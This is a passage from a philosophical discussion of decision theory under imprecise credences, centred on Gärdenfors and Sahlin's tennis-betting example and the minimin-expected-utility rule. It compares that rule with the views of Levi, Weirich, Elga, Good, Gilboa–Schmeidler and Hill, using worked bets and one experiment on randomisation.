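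So a strict Bayesian has good reasons to put off a decision in matches B and C, or to avoid a long commitment, but resilience gives her no reason to refuse a single now-or-never bet. She might say that people refuse it out of a habit that serves them well when they can wait. That may be true, but it would explain Miss Julie's reluctance without justifying it. Levi's random process is a useful check. Suppose it makes every chance equally likely. A win by player 1 then raises her credence to 2/3, just as in ordinary match B, yet her 0.5 for the first meeting is as well founded as in match A.

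### Does the other bettor know more?

In match C some people know who will win, and Miss Julie may fear that the person offering her the bet is one of them. If he also chooses which player she must back, he will choose the amateur. Let k be her credence that he both knows who will win and chooses her player this way. Her player then wins with probability 0.1k + 0.5(1 − k), or 0.5 − 0.4k, and the 30/20 bet is worth 5 − 20k. She should decline if k is above 1/4. She needs only one probability distribution for this, because the offer is evidence about which player is worse.

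The danger is smaller in match B. If she spreads her credence evenly over the possible chances, the weaker player's average chance of winning is 1/4. The bet is then worth 5 − 12.5k, and she should decline if k is above 0.4. In match A she presumably knows as much as he does. A strict Bayesian who puts k at 1/2 in matches B and C would therefore bet only on match A, as Miss Julie does.

If she can pick the player, she can choose by tossing a coin, which makes the other person's knowledge useless to him. Whether player 1's chance is 0.9 or 0.1, she is as likely to back the stronger player as the weaker, so the bet's expected utility is 5. If she still refuses, she must have some reason other than fear of a better-informed opponent. MMEU doesn't support a refusal either, provided she treats the toss and the bet as one option, because the minimum expected utility is then also 5. Once the coin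 has landed, though, she is again considering a bet on a particular player, and its minimum expected utility is below zero.

In Gärdenfors and Sahlin's version, the bet is on whoever serves first, so it matters how and when the players decide who serves. If they draw lots after the bettor accepts, nobody with inside knowledge has picked her side. Leaving aside any advantage from serving, she also knows that her player has a 0.5 chance of winning, which makes match C like Levi's random process. The example works as Gärdenfors and Sahlin intended only if she is betting on a particular player whose strength she doesn't know.

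### Counting the risk as part of the outcome

Weirich has a way of defending the refusal itself within expected utility theory. He counts everything that follows from a choice as part of its outcome, including the risk that the person takes. For match B, this means that Miss Julie's possible outcomes are winning 30 after betting on thin evidence and losing 20 after betting on thin evidence. If she dislikes taking that risk by an amount r, the bet's expected utility at a credence of 0.5 is

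0.5(30 − r) + 0.5(−20 − r) = 5 − r.

She should decline if r is more than 5. In match A, r is close to zero, so she accepts. This amounts to denying step 2 of the original argument, that the three bets have the same stakes. Weirich allows for sets of distributions, but his treatment of risk works equally well with a single distribution.

Some theorists object that this counts risk twice, because expected utility already takes it into account. Weirich answers that the risk is part of what happens when someone takes a risky option, and that a calculation that omits something she cares about is an unreliable guide to what she should do. He also distinguishes disliking risk from valuing each extra dollar less as one gets richer. His answer seems right for matches A and B. The credence of 0.5 and the value of money are the same in both matches, so neither quantity can already include the difference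 that r is meant to measure.

Circularity is also a threat, because the riskiness of a bet depends on how bad its outcomes are, which now depends on the risk. Weirich thinks the two normally reach an equilibrium. For example, if Miss Julie's dislike of the risk, r, is a tenth of the total loss she faces, then r = 0.1(20 + r), which gives r ≈ 2.2. If r were equal to the whole loss, the equation would be r = 20 + r, which has no finite solution.

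Weirich's proposal can explain some results that MMEU could not. Becker and Brownson's participants gave up more to avoid a vague urn than even its worst possible mix could explain, and a dislike of the vagueness itself would account for the rest. But r can have any value, including a negative one for somebody who enjoys betting on vague odds. Weirich regards this freedom as an advantage, since he doubts that a theory of choice should restrict attitudes to risk. It also means that the three matches can no longer count against expected utility theory, and without some limit on what belongs in an outcome, it is hard to think of an example that could.

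### Does thin evidence call for a range?

Many philosophers think that evidence like Miss Julie's for match B makes a precise credence unreasonable, whatever her attitude to risk. Carr quotes an argument from James M. Joyce about a coin from a factory that can produce any bias. If you spread your credence evenly over the biases, you must assign a probability of 17/101 to getting fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses. That is 1/606 higher than the probability of rolling a one with a fair die. Joyce asks whether you know enough to be sure that it would be a mistake to bet $100 on the die rather than on the coin.

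Miss Julie's 2/3 in match B came from the same even spread, so the complaint applies there too. One of Levi's other weightings, which favours player 2, would have given 5/9. She knows nothing about the players that supports one figure over the other.

Carr replies that a credence doesn't commit anyone to the view that the evidence supports exactly that number. Miss Julie can have a credence of 0.5 that a given player will win match B, have no idea what the chance is, and doubt whether 0.5 is the rational credence. Her exact credence is a fact about her mind and implies nothing definite about the tennis players.

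Carr also argues that ranges are as arbitrary as single numbers. If the evidence doesn't justify choosing 0.5, it also doesn't justify choosing the range from 0.2 to 0.8 over one that ends at 0.80001. Using the full range from 0 to 1 would avoid the problem, but since we hardly ever know the chances, we would have to use it for nearly everything we are unsure about. If the range has blurred edges instead, so that some probabilities count for more than others, we can use those weights to average the probabilities into one, which is Levi's collapse again.

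Gärdenfors and Sahlin have a partial answer to the charge of arbitrariness. In their theory, Miss Julie's attitude to risk sets the cut-off, but the evidence must still determine the order in which distributions are excluded.

Carr argues against the claim that evidence can require imprecise credences, but the defence of Miss Julie needs only the claim that it can permit them. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) treats this weaker claim as the natural view of such cases and cites Joyce's work of 2005 and 2010 among its sources. Carr's alternative also does not explain why Miss Julie turns down match B. On its most conservative version, doubts about whether a credence is rational affect how a person should bet only if they change the credence itself. A credence of 0.5 would then lead to the same choice in match B as in match A.

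Much depends on whether Miss Julie has really settled on 50% when she gives that answer for match B under pressure. In *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue that moving arbitrarily from a precise state of belief to an imprecise one is always irrational, although the opposite move can be rational. On their view, if she has settled on 50%, she can't rationally go back to a range just because someone offers her a bet. If she gave the number only because someone insisted on one, she may have had a range all along. Step 1 of the argument would then be false for match B, and her disagreement with the strict Bayesian would begin with her beliefs about the players, before anyone mentions a bet.

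## Is it rational to judge a bet by its lowest expected utility?

Even if Miss Julie has a range of probabilities for match B, she still needs a rule for choosing, and MMEU is only one candidate. Levi also thought rational people could have a range, but he proposed a different rule.

### Levi's rule and the three-way choice

Under Levi's rule, Miss Julie first keeps the E-admissible options, which are those that maximise expected utility under at least one distribution she may use. If several remain, she picks the one with the best security level, which in the simplest version is the utility of its worst outcome. For a single bet on match B, Levi's rule agrees with MMEU. If her probabilities for player 1 run from 0.25 to 0.75, the 30/20 bet has the higher expected utility under some of them and declining has the higher under others. Both options are therefore E-admissible, and she declines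 because declining has the better worst outcome.

Gärdenfors and Sahlin found a case where the two rules disagree. It has two possible states of the world, and the probability p of the first lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Option | Utility in first state | Utility in second state | Expected utility | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −10 | 12 | 12 − 22p | −1.2 |
| Second | 11 | −9 | 20p − 9 | −1 |
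| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MMEU picks the safe option. Levi's rule excludes it, because the first option has an expected utility above 0 whenever p is below about 0.545, and the second whenever p is above 0.45, so at least one of them beats the safe option at every value of p. Each is best for part of the range, so both are E-admissible. Levi's rule then picks the second because its worst outcome is −9, compared with −10 for the first.

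The rules disagree only when the safe option pays between −1 and 1. At p = 0.5 both risky options are worth 1, and at any other p the better of them is worth more. If the safe option paid more than 1, it would be best at p = 0.5, and Levi would choose it too. If it paid less than −1, MMEU would select the second option instead.

People often have good reason to choose an option they know will not turn out best. A safe payment of 2 would be worse than the 12 available in one state and the 11 available in the other, but at p = 0.5 it would have the highest expected utility. A payment of 0 can't be defended this way, because no value of p gives it the highest expected utility. Its only advantage is that its value doesn't depend on p.

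Gärdenfors and Sahlin answered the charge that their rule, MMEU, is too cautious by arguing that someone who discards unreliable distributions has already taken a risk. Levi therefore built a case in which no distributions are discarded. The first option pays 55 or −45, the second pays −46 or 54, and the third pays 0 for certain, and p may be anything from 0 to 1. MMEU still picks the third option, although at every p at least one of the other two has a higher expected utility. Levi picks the first.

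Levi also describes a single bet on which the two rules disagree if MMEU is applied to the possible chances. In his earlier case, every chance is possible, but her credences run only from 3/8 to 5/8. A bet that wins 7/8 or loses 1/8 has an expected utility of at least 1/4 on every credence she may use, so Levi says she should accept it. Its lowest expected utility over the possible chances is −1/8, so under MMEU she should decline. Gärdenfors and Sahlin can avoid this result by applying MMEU to her credences, as they said they intended.

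### What happens when an option is removed

Gärdenfors and Sahlin objected that, under Levi's rule, removing an option that would not have been chosen can reverse the choice between the other two. Without the first option, declining is best whenever p is below 0.45, so this safe option becomes E-admissible, and its security level of 0 beats the second option's −9. Miss Julie would therefore choose the second option from all three, but the safe option from the remaining two.

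This breaks a condition that the economist Amartya Sen called property alpha and others call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, an option that is unacceptable in a larger set must not be the only acceptable one in a smaller set that still contains the option chosen from the larger set. MMEU always satisfies the condition, because an option's lowest expected utility doesn't depend on what else is available.

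Levi replied that an admissible option need not be the best one. In the three-way choice, he does not rank the second option above the safe one. Each has the higher expected utility under some of her permissible distributions, so expected utility can't rank them. The safe option is ruled out because it doesn't have the highest expected utility of the three under any of these distributions. The reversal would be a contradiction only if her choices revealed a ranking, and Levi thinks Gärdenfors and Sahlin wrongly assumed that they do.

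The missing option does make a relevant difference. Worry about a low p is a reason to play safe when only the second option and the safe one are available, but a reason to choose the first option when that is available too. However, Levi's reply has the awkward consequence that a bookmaker can get Miss Julie to take the second option by adding another bet that she won't take.

### Two bets that cannot lose together

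MMEU seems to do badly when bets on match B come in pairs. Suppose a bookmaker offers Miss Julie the 30/20 bet on player 1 and then the same bet on player 2. She declines each on its own, although taking both would pay her 10 whoever won.

If she knows that both offers are coming, she can start from the second decision and reason backwards.

| First bet | Second bet | Lowest expected utility |
|---|---|---|
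| Accepted | Accept | 10 |
| Accepted | Decline | −7.5 |
| Declined | Accept | −7.5 |
| Declined | Decline | 0 |

She will accept the second bet only if she has accepted the first. Her first decision is therefore a choice between 10 and 0, and under MMEU she should accept. She doesn't have to commit to the second bet in advance, because once she holds the first, the second removes all her risk. If the second offer comes as a surprise, she ends up with nothing, but she didn't knowingly turn down a certain gain.

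Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used a similar pair of bets to argue that perfectly rational people always have precise credences. In the first bet, a person loses $10 if some statement is true and wins $15 if it is false. The second bet reverses these outcomes. She knows that both bets are coming, cares only about money, and will not change her mind about the statement in between. Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational person in this position must accept at least one bet. Anyone with a precise credence will do so, because the first bet is attractive if her credence in the statement is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%.

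Elga then asks which rule could require someone with a range, say from 10% to 80%, to accept at least one bet. Rules that leave each bet optional allow her to refuse both. Betting by the midpoint of her range, 45%, would prevent this, but it would also require her to value a $100 ticket at exactly $45. If her evidence is too thin to support an exact credence, it is odd for it to support an exact price. Other rules require her to accept the second bet because she refused the first. Elga objects that, once she has refused the first bet, the second has the same consequences as it would have had on its own, so she must be free to refuse it in both cases or in neither.

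In 2010 Elga counted MMEU among the rules that allow a person to refuse both bets. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he withdrew this claim and accepted the backward reasoning. He credited the point to correspondence with the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld and to Sahlin and Weirich's *Unsharp sharpness*, which defends MMEU against his argument. But Elga's objection to the midpoint rule still has some force against MMEU. With a range from 10% to 80%, MMEU sets the highest buying price for the $100 ticket at exactly $10 and the lowest selling price at exactly $80.

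Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects to the backward reasoning. Someone who pays 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains in London at midday on New Year's Day 2025 might easily have refused it, with the same evidence and desires. Mahtani regards this instability as a sign of imprecise credences. If Miss Julie's choices are unstable in this way, she can't predict whether she will take the second bet, so she can't reason backwards from that choice.

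But a rough prediction is enough. Suppose that after accepting the first bet, she would decline the second on a whim with probability q. The lowest expected utility of accepting the first bet is then

10(1 − q) − 7.5q = 10 − 17.5q,

which is above zero as long as q is below 4/7. Declining the first bet has a minimum of 0 at most, so she should accept unless she is more likely than not to back out. Mahtani's objection succeeds if Miss Julie has no idea what she will do. Either answer to the first offer might then leave her holding a single bet, both answers have a minimum of −7.5, and MMEU allows her to decline.

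### Letting a coin choose

Miss Julie doesn't need a second offer if she can toss a coin to decide which player to back, because the toss gives the 30/20 bet an expected utility of 5 whatever p is. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa suggested this method for bets with vague probabilities in 1961.

The coin also largely settles the three-way choice. If she tosses it to choose between the two risky options, her expected utility is 0.5 in the first state and 1.5 in the second. Both exceed the safe option's 0, so the safe option is no longer best under MMEU. In Levi's version, the coin toss has an expected utility of 4.5 in either state. Levi pointed this out himself but denied that such a coin toss is always available.

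But she has to stick to the result, and under MMEU she should pull out once she knows which player the coin has picked. Suppose the coin has landed but is still covered, and she can either accept the bet now or look first. Accepting now is worth 5. If she looks, she will decline whichever side is up, and get 0. So under MMEU she should pay up to 5 to avoid seeing the coin, although seeing it would give her no information about the players. Elga mentions, as a known result, that MMEU sometimes requires a person to pay to avoid relevant information.

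The rule seems to have a fault. Miss Julie can foresee that, whatever she learns, she will refuse a bet she now thinks worth taking. A strict Bayesian with a credence of 0.5 values the bet at 5 both before and after looking.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested whether people accept Raiffa's argument once they have heard it. Each participant made one choice. A bet on white had a 49% chance of winning, while bets on green and on yellow depended on an urn with an unknown mix of the two. Some participants could also have someone else toss a coin after the draw to choose between green and yellow for them. One video explained that the coin gives a 50% chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. Another explained that once the coin has landed, the chance of winning is unknown again.

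Someone who follows MMEU and keeps every possible mix should choose the coin when it is offered and white otherwise. Without the coin option, 45% chose white after the standard instructions, and 58% did after also watching both videos. With the coin option, the share fell from 37% to 23%. Each group had 54 to 60 people, and neither change is conclusive by itself. The gap between 58% and 23% is statistically clear, although Kuzmics and colleagues decided to test it only after seeing the data. It suggests that many people still avoid vague bets after thinking about Raiffa's coin, unless someone else tosses it for them. The 23% who chose white over the coin do not fit MMEU or strict Bayesianism.

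### Must everyone be cautious?

Weirich doubts that a rational person must be as cautious about outcomes as MMEU requires. Levi makes a similar complaint about security levels. He thinks a rational person may measure security by either the worst payoff or the lowest expected utility over the possible mixes, depending on her values. In Ellsberg's urn, all the bets tie on the first measure because each might pay nothing, while the second gives the popular choices, as MMEU does.

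Weirich prefers a rule that I. J. Good proposed in 1952, which allows any option that maximises expected utility under at least one distribution in the person's set. This is the first step of Levi's rule without the second. Under Good's rule, Miss Julie must accept the 30/20 bet on match A, where she keeps only p = 0.5, but may accept or decline it on match B. The rule therefore supports the judgement behind the example without requiring bolder people to decline the bet on match B.

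The rule does less well with a series of bets. Miss Julie may decline the bet on player 1 because p could be 0.25, then decline the bet on player 2 because p could be 0.75, and so miss a guaranteed gain of 10. Mahtani points out that backward reasoning doesn't help, because under a rule that permits either answer to the second offer, she can't predict which she will give.

Weirich considers a worse case, in which the probability of rain is between 0.4 and 0.6. Good's rule lets someone pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't, which guarantees a loss of 20 cents. Weirich replies that the buyer should take into account the bets she already holds. That is good advice, but it doesn't always prevent a certain loss. Suppose each ticket costs 59 cents and she has bought the first. If the probability of rain is 0.4, she expects to lose 19 cents.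 Buying the second ticket turns this into a certain loss of 18 cents, so Good's rule permits it. To rule out the loss, she would have to compare whole series of purchases in advance and then keep to her plan, and Elga's objection to such plans applies. Under MMEU she would never have bought the first ticket.

### Axioms, confidence and stakes

In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler derived a rule of the same form as MMEU by weakening the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Gärdenfors and Sahlin had not derived MMEU from more basic principles. The independence axiom implies that someone who likes two options equally must like a coin toss between them just as much. MMEU violates it, because each bet on match B has a minimum expected utility of −7.5, while a coin toss between the two bets has a minimum of 5. Gilboa and Schmeidler require independence only for mixtures with an option whose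 value is certain. They also assume that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. Together with some more routine axioms, these assumptions imply that the person chooses by the lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions.

Their theory keeps only the second step of the 1982 theory, and Weirich's complaint still applies, now to the axiom about mixtures. Someone who enjoys vague odds might prefer either bet to a coin toss that cancels the vagueness, and it isn't obvious why that would be irrational.

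Chateauneuf and Faro's 2009 theory keeps more of Gärdenfors and Sahlin's theory. It gives each probability distribution a degree of confidence between 0 and 1 and sets aside those below a threshold. It then divides the expected utility under each remaining distribution by the confidence in that distribution, and judges the option by the lowest result. A distribution that only just passes the threshold therefore counts for less than one the bettor fully trusts, whereas under MMEU it counts in full.

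If losing 20 is the worst thing that can happen to Miss Julie and we measure utility from there, the 30/20 bet yields 50 or 0, and declining yields 20. Suppose she has full confidence in p = 0.5 and confidence c in both 0.25 and 0.75. Declining scores 20. The bet scores 25 at p = 0.5 and 12.5/c at p = 0.25, so she declines if c is above 0.625 and accepts if it is lower. Under MMEU she would decline in both cases, as long as she retained 0.25. The drawback of this refinement is that it depends on the exact confidence values, whereas MMEU depends only on their order.

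Gärdenfors and Sahlin let the cut-off vary from one decision to another but gave no rule for how. In 2013, Brian Hill proposed keeping the ranking of distributions and the choice by lowest expected utility, but tying the cut-off to the stakes, so that the more important the decision, the more distributions the person must take into account. How quickly the set grows depends on how cautious she is.

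Miss Julie might then keep only p = 0.5 for a bet on match B that wins 3 or loses 2, and accept it. For a bet that wins 30 or loses 20, she might also keep 0.25 and 0.75, and decline. With a fixed cut-off, MMEU would give the same answer to both bets because the odds are the same. Hill's version seems closer to how sensible people treat small bets, but it requires her to keep track of what she has already staked, since ten of the small bets on the same player add up to the large one she refused.
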